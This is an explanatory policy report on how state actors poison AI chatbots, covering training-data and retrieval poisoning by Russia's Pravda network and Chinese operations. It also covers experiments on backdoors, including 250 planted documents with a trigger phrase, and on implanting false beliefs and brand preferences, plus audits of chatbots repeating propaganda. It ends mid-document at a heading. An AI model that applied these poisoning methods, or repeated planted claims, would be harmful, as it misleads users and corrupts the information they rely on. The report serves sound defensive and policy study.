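# Governance responses to AI model poisoning as a threat to information integrity

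## What is AI model poisoning, and why does it matter for information integrity?

AI model poisoning means planting text where AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it, so that their answers change. Anybody who can publish a web page can try it, including companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products. Governments worry mainly about state-linked actors, meaning government bodies and the companies, outlets and individuals that work for them or align closely with them. These actors publish political claims in bulk, and a chatbot may then repeat those claims to someone who has never visited the original sites and might have distrusted them after seeing them.

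Much of the public discussion concerns one Russian operation, the Pravda network, which republishes Kremlin-friendly material on well over a hundred websites. Researchers know a lot about how it works and who built it, but less about why it was built. To follow the debate over it, readers need some idea of how a chatbot arrives at an answer.

### From web page to answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models (LLMs), neural networks that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To collect this text, programs called crawlers follow links across the web and save the pages they find. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free public archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, puts each monthly release at roughly two billion pages.

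Site owners can make their pages easier or harder to crawl. The Pravda sites offer sitemaps, machine-readable directories of their pages that let a crawler work through a whole site quickly. Glassbridge, a cluster of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text in them.

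Developers then filter the pages, removing duplicates, spam and pages that score poorly on automated measures of quality. Each company uses its own largely unpublished methods. The remaining pages become training data. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical settings inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. The finished model keeps no index of its training pages, so nobody can simply look up which page a given claim came from. Developers then adjust the model using sample conversations and ratings of its answers, which turn a text predictor into an assistant that responds to questions and declines some requests. They write or commission much of that material themselves, so an outsider with a website has little direct influence over it.

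Many chatbots add a last step called retrieval. When asked about recent events, the chatbot queries a search engine and gives the model text from some of the results along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer, often with links to the pages. Retrieval does not change the model's weights.

Training-data poisoning plants text in the data a model learns from, and retrieval poisoning plants it in the web pages a chatbot looks up while answering. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, researchers at the British think tank Demos call it "RAG poisoning" (for retrieval-augmented generation) when someone places false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find in their searches.

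Getting into the training data is a matter of surviving each stage in turn. DFRLab counted 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, a steep rise and still a speck in the archive. A crawled page may never reach a model. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, got nearly 10,000 pages of its "Reliable Russian News" site into Common Crawl during 2023, yet DFRLab could not prompt a large Meta model from that period into reproducing any of the site's content. (Failure to recite a page is weak evidence that the model never saw it, since models memorise only a fraction of what they read.)

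False content can reach a model's answers faster through retrieval than through training. A page published this morning can appear in an answer this afternoon if it ranks well for the query. Ranking well is easiest in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) explains that a model that finds no mainstream coverage of a topic will retrieve from whatever sites do cover it, and that propagandists often create sites to be retrieved in this way.

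The two routes also differ in their remedies. A chatbot's operator can block a domain from retrieval as soon as someone identifies it. Once the domain's material has shaped the model's weights, DFRLab sees no fix except retraining the whole model at great expense. Press coverage often conflates the two routes. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describes the infiltration of data that chatbots retrieve. Meduza summarized the same findings but attributed the attack to training data in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*.

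### Information integrity and foreign manipulation

In a 2023 policy brief on digital platforms, the United Nations defined information integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. Planted falsehoods obviously damage accuracy, but the harm to reliability is easier to miss. People judge a claim partly by who makes it, and a chatbot presents claims from a state broadcaster, a ministry and a newspaper in the same tone. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of election questions for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, found that AI search assistants rarely identified state-affiliated sources as such, even though their answers were generally factual. Users can follow the links to check the sources, but few may do so. According to GDI, 60% of searches end without a click.

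European officials place poisoning within a wider category, foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states or others, working directly or through proxies. The content need not be false, so a hundred coordinated sites that conceal who runs them could meet the definition with accurate stories. Because prosecutors would have nothing to charge in most cases, governments look to AI developers and search companies for help.

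### Problems that resemble poisoning

Chatbots also make some errors that rules against planted text will do little to prevent. A model can invent a court case or a quotation because it produces plausible wording whether or not it has the facts. Engineers call this hallucination, and because no false page caused the error, there is no publisher to trace or site to block.

States also use AI to write propaganda for people to read, which is different from feeding propaganda to AI. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a network of websites with AI-generated articles. The company's analysts judge that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, very likely runs it with support from Russian military intelligence. InternetUA reports that OpenAI blocked accounts linked to a Russian network called Rybar that had used ChatGPT to produce content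 for influence campaigns. The EEAS found that AI was used in 147 of the 540 FIMI incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27%, but it was chiefly counting the use of AI to produce or distribute content, so the figure does not show how often anyone tried to poison a model.

Developers can also slant a chatbot themselves, without any outsider planting material, by rewarding certain answers during the adjustment stage or instructing the chatbot to avoid a subject. Sometimes they do this because a government demands it. A duty to screen sources doesn't address such slanting, because it relies on developers wanting to keep propaganda out.

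### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network on 12 February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), which gave the operation its other name, described 193 sites from three periods. The oldest group, 147 portals created from 2013 onwards, carried mostly bland local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites, created in 2022 after the full-scale invasion, were aimed at Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities such as Kherson and Mariupol. The last five, with addresses like pravda-fr and pravda-en, opened in the summer of 2023 for Western countries that supported Ukraine.

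All the content on the sites was copied from elsewhere. Software took posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translated them where necessary and published them around the clock. The five Western sites put out 152,464 articles in under three months. Nobody seems to have checked the translations, since one article called Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, "the Column".

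The operators took more care over search engines. VIGINUM found that the French site reached the top of Google for narrow queries tied to the day's events, but did not appear among the first results for broad ones such as "Russia War". Its analysis considered human searchers and did not discuss language models, but chatbots with web search often send similar narrow queries.

Two days later, VIGINUM published a second part, which named the company behind the sites as TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's logo had appeared in the footers of early portals beside the Russian words for "development and technical support", and an email address on some of the same pages belonged to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. He had worked in 2015 and 2016 for an IT enterprise under the Crimean government's information ministry. VIGINUM also noticed technical similarities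 to Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not establish a link. It hypothesized that TigerWeb was a contractor for an unknown operator. The EU sanctioned both the company and Shevchenko in 2025, but it is still unclear who, if anyone, commissions the work.

The Pravda network kept expanding after it was exposed. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, traced its spread during 2024 to more countries and languages across Europe, Africa and Asia. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*, by March 2026 it was translating material into more than eighty languages for more than 150 websites. Its five largest sources were the Russian outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT.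 DFRLab calls this practice information laundering, which means republishing a state outlet's content through other sites to hide its origin. The origin is not always well hidden, and VIGINUM could list the French site's sources because they appeared at the bottom of each article.

Sadeghi and Blachez gave the usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, and journalists repeated it. It matches an estimate in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation. The group's researchers randomly picked ten of the network's 97 distinct sites, counted what each published over 48 hours in January and February 2025, and extrapolated to about 20,000 articles every two days across the network, or more than 3.6 million a year. This estimate is based on early 2025 rather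 than 2024, and it is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site for the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined.

The number looks too high as a total for 2024. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* reported a direct count of more than 3.7 million articles by spring 2025, which also includes output from 2023 and early 2025. The number is more plausible as an annual rate, since *Pravda Network*, by the fact-checking site Myth Detector, gives a running total of 5,089,708 by 8 August 2025.

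Few people read this material. The five original Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The American Sunlight Project found that the later American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels the group examined had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, their photographs overlapped or were misaligned, and scrolling sometimes did not work.

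### "LLM grooming" and the question of intent

The American Sunlight Project suggested in a February 2025 report that the roughly 10,000 articles published each day, which had almost no human readers, were intended for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text to influence large language models rather than people. It compared the technique with search engine optimisation, which web designers developed in the 1990s to get their pages into search results.

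Grooming language models is one of three proposed motives for the Pravda network, and the three could operate together. The network might also want to saturate the web so that other sites pick up its material, or to have people meet the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim easier to believe. There is evidence for saturation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia has many human readers and is also a staple of training data, so the same link can serve to reach people or to groom models.

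The case for grooming rests on indirect signs, some weaker than others. The network's huge volume and neglect of human visitors are consistent with a machine audience, but also with an operator who has cheap software and nobody checking the results. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but that is when a single German web address was registered. According to VIGINUM, the operators began building the very similar Ukrainian sites in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, though they may have adopted the aim of grooming later.

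The most quoted evidence of the Pravda network's intent is a remark by Dougan, who told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez treat that intent as confirmed and cite the remark as a foreshadowing. Dougan's own network, CopyCop, is separate from the Pravda sites' parent operation, although that operation has amplified CopyCop articles. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but it does not establish what TigerWeb was trying to do.

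Officials and experts still express different degrees of certainty about whether the network targets language models. DFRLab wrote in April 2026 that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the models' responses. In March 2026, the EEAS wrote that Portal Kombat is "suspected" of LLM grooming, although Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, stated in the foreword to the same report that operators are grooming models. "Suspected" fits the public evidence better.

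Intent matters for sanctions and for whether an operation counts as FIMI, but it matters less to the person reading a chatbot's answer. In the Riga study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources to the Pravda network. Most led to overt Russian state media and institutions, which publish for human readers and can appear in a chatbot's search results without a covert scheme.

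Regulators can address how web pages influence AI answers without first determining anyone's motives. Source evaluation rules would require developers to judge how reliable a source is before they train on it, retrieve it or cite it. Source weighting rules would require them to show how much influence each source has, through its share of the training data or its rank in retrieval. Provenance rules would require them to disclose where their training data came from, when they collected it and how they processed it.

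## How does planted or state-controlled text change what a model says?

A language model learns opinions the same way it learns grammar, by learning to predict what text usually comes next. If most Chinese-language text about the Communist Party praises it, a model trained on that text becomes more likely to produce praise. This can happen without anyone trying to influence a model, and the best evidence on the effect of training data concerns such a case, in which a government shaped news for its own citizens. Researchers have also studied text planted deliberately to change a model's behavior, but mostly in small models and with artificial goals.

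### State media in the training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports six connected studies. Five deal with China, where newspapers print articles that the government's Publicity Department has scripted.

The researchers first looked for this material in CulturaX, an open dataset of web text for training models, because commercial developers do not disclose their own data. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they compared the dataset's 189.5 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Party. A program split each document into runs of five words and scored the overlap with the state articles. The threshold for a match was 0.2 on a scale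 that runs to 1, so a matching document may share passages with a state article without being a copy of it. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, passed the threshold, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* gives a peak of 24% among documents mentioning Party plenums.

Only about 12% of these documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where people and websites repost official wording. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched another open dataset, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media domains and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese text. The UC San Diego figures give a similar result, since 12% of 1.64%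 is also about 0.2%. The datasets differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but a list of state-owned domains would probably catch only a small part of state-written text.

Waight and colleagues tested five commercial models for memorised phrases, because finding text in an open dataset does not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on it. They gave each model the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive state media phrases and 1,000 phrases from general Chinese web text, and counted how often it produced nearly the right ending. A model that had not been trained on the phrases would score close to zero. The models completed 3–10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones.

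To get causal evidence, the group had to train a model themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with publicly downloadable weights, because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, as *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains. They continued its training on state-scripted news and compared its answers with those of the original. After 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese-language questions nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The original had answered that China was an autocratic country, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model called it democratic and referred to "people's democracy".

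*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* also tests training on unscripted state news and general Chinese web text. Both made the answers more favourable too, though scripted news had the largest effect. General web text may have this effect because some of it repeats state media, but the experiment cannot separate that from other features of Chinese writing. The answers also changed in other languages, especially those with similar scripts, such as Japanese.

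This experiment establishes that state news can shift a model's political answers, but it is weaker evidence of how far state news has shifted ChatGPT's or Claude's. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* urges caution because recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The experiment trained Llama 2 on state news last and in a concentrated dose, whereas in a commercial model's training data such articles are scattered among billions of other pages.

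### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model on different data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state influence in the models' answers. They asked the same political questions in Chinese and English because state-controlled text should have the most effect in the state's own language.

In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, nine bilingual annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language had been used to prompt each one. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance, so it is unlikely that GPT-3.5 simply answers more favourably in Chinese whatever the country. When language models were used as judges, the share for questions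 about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

A further study used 822 political queries that people had typed into ChatGPT in Chinese, instead of questions written by researchers. Claude 3 Sonnet again gave the more favourable answer to the Chinese version nearly 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did so about 68% of the time.

In these two studies, changing the language clearly changes the answer. Given the Llama experiment, it is reasonable to infer that training data explains the change, but developers' later adjustments might also work differently in different languages.

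The last study covered 37 countries where one language predominates and at least 70% of that language's speakers live in the country. Across 6,051 prompts, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. In countries with a "very serious" press freedom situation, judges found Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer more favourable than its English one 75% of the time, compared with 54% where the situation was "good".

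The researchers stress that this result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages. Models may also have learned caution about particular governments. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% concerning five freer ones. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch. A model can learn about such a law from an accurate news report, so a deferential answer does not always come from propaganda in the training data.

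The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and the companies had retired most of its models by the time it was published. The group therefore reran the audits on models that were current in spring 2026. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all nine still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. The cross-country pattern also held. This time the researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer. Refusals had previously counted as answers and usually lost the comparison.

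DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed only a small gap between languages. Its English answers were already strongly pro-China, so the Chinese ones could go little further. The language gap can therefore understate influence, and a regulator who used it as the only test would give a good score to a model that was equally slanted in every language.

Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since *Memorization Evidence* notes that the newer models could write longer completions and were told to continue the text without commentary. The training experiment's results still come from Llama 2.

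State-controlled text can change what a model says even if no one planned to influence AI. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that governments "control media systems with chatbots in mind". The paper calls the influence so far "indirect and unintentional", but warns that states now have a reason to pursue it on purpose. Ordinary state news is not poisoning under the definition used here, even if it changes a model in the same way.

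### Which languages depend most on state media?

Li and colleagues extended the search for state media to 136 countries and 114 languages. They counted any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. The shares were 6.4% for Scottish Gaelic and 6.8% for Māori, but all of those pages came from editorially independent outlets.

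State media accounted for only 0.36% of crawled English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Within that small share, outlets under editorial control went from 39% of pages to 93%. The last jump, after mid-2024, happened mainly because independent publishers began to block web crawlers, and their pages fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed far less. The 93% depends somewhat on labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 list to every year, and that list had just moved the US agency behind Voice of America into the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

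### How many documents does deliberate planting take?

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they are trained on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption with what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each.

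Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training text of language models of different sizes. The documents were designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In smaller follow-up experiments, where the hidden behaviour was switching from English to German, the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the text.

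Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether any of the backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into a chatbot. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 250 planted documents, which concerns a secret phrase, to Russian propaganda. Ordinary web pages do not contain the phrase, so a model learns about it only from the planted documents, however much other text it is trained on. A claim about who started a war has to compete with every other page on the subject, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of those pages. A propagandist also needs the claim to appear when people ask about the war in their own words, so a hidden phrase that the public would have to type would be of little use.

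Researchers need a different test to measure a change in what a model treats as true. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false ending to the same prompt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that all support one false fact. The fact generally did not take hold with 500 documents. It typically took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000, and more outlandish facts needed more. That is eight to forty times the number needed for the gibberish backdoor, even though the training was concentrated on documents written for the purpose.

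Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to what a propagandist would do. They trained models from scratch on web text, of which between 0.001% and 0.1% was planted material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted material contained no hidden phrase. The trained models leaned towards the favoured company, including on questions that did not appear in the planted text.

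The effect faded when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, especially in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring about commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more adjustment. But a small shift can still matter if millions of people ask the question.

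Graf and colleagues also examined whether someone without a website could get text into training data. They simulated posts in public comment sections and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry such text into the finished dataset, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of a comparable dataset. Text in online advertisements did not get through, because crawlers do not capture it. They also found that when developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training, the rewriting removes gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims. Natural-sounding propaganda may therefore be harder to remove than the gibberish documents used to create a backdoor.

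The roughly 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl make up about 0.002% of a monthly release. That share looks similar to the lowest dose in the company experiment, but it was measured before any filtering, and the pages cover hundreds of subjects. The evidence is too thin to conclude that the network has changed a major model's answers this way, or that it could not. No experiment described here combines a large model, training from scratch and a contested political claim. Souly and colleagues used gibberish, Graf and colleagues used small models and brand preferences, and Waight and colleagues added their political text at the end of training.

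### How a data void determines an answer

Retrieval poisoning avoids most of these difficulties because the planted text only has to influence a single answer. In one example from NewsGuard, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot cited an article claiming that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. The article appeared on AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that VIGINUM traced to employees of Chinese state media.

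An invented event creates a data void because reporters don't write about it until someone asks them to check it. If a user asks a chatbot about a fictitious petition dated after the model's training ended, the model has learned nothing specific that would contradict the story. The search index ranks pages by how well they match the query, along with signals of quality and popularity. The best matches for the petition may be pages published by whoever invented it, whereas on a subject such as a presidential election, a propaganda site would have to outrank thousands of established pages.

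The model then bases its answer largely on the top few results. If three of them are copies of one article, they can look like three sources that agree. A careful model might detect that no major newspaper has covered such a large petition, but only from the absence of such articles in the results. The search results don't change the model's weights, so the same model would have no trace of the story with search switched off.

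A subject can also be a data void only for chatbots, even when newspaper subscribers can read plenty about it. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that prominent Western outlets put their work behind paywalls and that most major legacy media sites block AI companies' crawlers because the companies do not pay for access. State media, by contrast, is usually free.

Li and colleagues tested how one government's media can change models' answers about disputed territories. They asked four models 720 questions, in different languages, about which country each of 251 territories belonged to, and controlled which articles the models could retrieve. When a model was given only the state media of the country associated with the question's language, its answers moved towards that country's claims. Answers differed most between languages when the models retrieved English-language articles,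 which governments publish mainly for foreigners. The researchers could not tell whether this was because those articles were more slanted or because English text influenced the models more.

Mixing articles from all the rival countries made the answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their measure of accuracy. Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to who owns a disputed island, but the result suggests that balancing propaganda from several governments is a poor substitute for a reliable source. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and newer ones may weigh retrieved text better.

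Correction can be almost as quick as the attack. If the operator blocks AmigoNews, or a fact-checker publishes a page that ranks above it, the next person to ask may get a different answer. But removing a site from one search index doesn't remove it from others, and the same model can draw on different pages depending on who supplies the search. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes an audit of how chatbots answer questions about Iran in Persian. The researchers had to redo it after discovering that the service they were using had silently connected some models, including DeepSeek and Mistral, to an outside search index called Exa. The people behind a blocked site can also register a new domain.

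### What the two routes imply for rules

A rule against training-data poisoning has to work mostly before training begins, while a developer can still leave a document out. After training, the options short of retraining the model are poor. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security institute, describes attempts to make trained models unlearn particular material as immature and costly. Instruction tuning and training on clean data can weaken planted associations, as the experiments found, but a developer would first have to know what to look for. A company that has released a model's weights cannot correct the copies other people have already downloaded.

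Waiting for the next model is not a dependable remedy either. Newer models have replaced those in the *Nature* paper but still show a pro-government tilt in Chinese, presumably because developers keep drawing training data from much the same web. Duties would have to fall on the developers who choose the data, and perhaps also on those who compile open datasets, because one decision about a dataset such as FineWeb can affect many models.

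When a chatbot retrieves web pages to answer questions, a check before release would achieve little, because new pages can appear in its search results at any time. Rules would need to require continuing monitoring and a fast response, especially around elections. They would also need to cover the company that runs the search index, which may be neither the model's developer nor the chatbot's operator. The operator can correct future answers within hours, but cannot easily undo the effect on people who have already read a false one. A false claim that a model learned in training is harder for a user to distrust and for a regulator to investigate, because it lacks the source link that usually accompanies a retrieved claim.

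State media complicates both kinds of rule because so much of its influence is unintended. A law against only covert or coordinated manipulation would not cover a government newspaper that publishes openly under its own name. A ban on official domains would miss most of the recirculated Chinese text in CulturaX, and a ban on all state-funded media would remove public broadcasters that supply much of the usable text in Scottish Gaelic or Māori. Filtering out such text also has drawbacks, which a later section examines. In English, the controlled outlets' share has risen since 2024 mostly because independent publishers withdrew their pages, so regaining some of that journalism, for instance by paying for it, might do as much good as blocking propaganda.

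## How often do chatbots repeat claims planted by states?

Published figures range from about 5% to about 70%, mostly because researchers designed their tests differently. Some asked about obscure rumours and others about ordinary news. They also disagreed on whether to count a link to a Russian site, a mention of a false claim, or an endorsement of one as a failure. None of these figures is the share of everyday answers that contain state propaganda, because outsiders don't know how often people ask chatbots the kinds of questions that lead to these failures.

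### NewsGuard's 33%

The argument began with a NewsGuard audit that Sadeghi and Blachez published in March 2025. They questioned ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

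Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, describes three ways of asking about each story: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a malign request like one a propagandist might make. These prompts produced 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in total, of which 56 linked to the Pravda network.

NewsGuard has run many such audits, and its figures vary widely. Lawfare gives a rate of 31.75% for a July 2024 test of stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that uses fake local newspapers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a rise from 18% to 35% over the following year for false news claims in general. This rise does not necessarily mean that chatbots became worse at recognizing falsehoods, because they also refused fewer questions. In 2024 most of them declined many questions about news and politics,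 but by 2025 they answered every prompt, often after searching the web. Rates also differed widely between chatbots. Inflection's chatbot gave false claims in 57% of its answers, while Claude and Gemini did so least often, even though Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study in a Harvard journal, made the sharpest criticism of NewsGuard. It objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and had chosen obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. It also accused NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published breakdown lists debunks separately, so this last charge is hard to check without the answers themselves.

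NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later should expect different results, because it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and reliable reporting later catches up and developers adjust their models. This is a reasonable defence of its monthly audits but a weaker one of the March 2025 test, which included stories nearly three years old.

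### The later audits

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025, reusing five of NewsGuard's prompts and adding eight others. Six months later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of how often chatbots cite Russian state sources on the war in Ukraine.

Demos followed in July 2026 with a test built around a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force. The EU and the United States have sanctioned the group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the method, and one of the researchers summarises the results in *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026). GDI's study of data voids appeared in October, and the Riga study of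 Latvian election questions by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues appeared in November.

Two Princeton researchers published the largest audit in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) explains how they wrote software to generate questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, so they could ask chatbots thousands of them.

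| Audit | Systems | Questions and answers | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 false stories, three phrasings each; 450 answers | False story repeated | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 questions in English; 416 answers | False claim supported; Pravda site cited | 5%; 8% |
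| ISD (Maristany de las Casas), October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian; 300 answers | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| Demos (Miller), July 2026 | One model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral | 50 claims in English, French and German; 3,000 answers | Claim endorsed or treated as legitimate; topic discussed without flagging the sanctioned source | 16.6%; 30.9% |
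| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Questions on data voids; 128 answers per model | Contested or false claim repeated, with or without a caveat | 70%; 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Election questions in Russian, English and Latvian; 18,263 answers | Hostile-state source cited | 34.6% in Russian; 9.8% in English; 4.0% in Latvian |
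| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Five leading models | 6,000 questions; nearly 90,000 answers | Answer aligned with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Hard questions and ordinary ones

The ISD study isolates the effect of wording best, because the same chatbots received neutral, biased and malicious questions on the same topics. One neutral question was how European states support Ukrainian refugees. In the malicious version, a supposed journalist requested sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. ChatGPT cited them nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok's rate hardly changed.

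GDI made its questions harder still by asking about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russia had not captured. The 70% figure therefore describes how chatbots perform when they have little or no mainstream coverage to draw on.

Demos also chose difficult material. One claim it tested was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products, which Miller himself called "lurid". A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, summarises the finding as a chatbot playing along about one time in six when someone asks leading questions about invented stories. That is a fair description of the 16.6%, but the result still matters because any large model should be able to recognise the meat story as implausible, whatever the question suggests.

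Greene and Shapiro tested chatbots at scale and found that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with narratives the Kremlin was promoting, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was even lower for questions derived from ordinary news. In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, they attribute the alarming figures in earlier work mainly to small samples and also criticise opaque ways of choosing questions.

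Hard questions are still useful in an audit. Someone who has just watched a fake video is likely to ask a question that assumes it is real, and a propagandist can choose which subjects to flood with propaganda. An audit built from ordinary questions would mostly miss these cases. But it would be a mistake to present the failure rate on hard questions as the rate for all chatbot users.

### Links, mentions and endorsements

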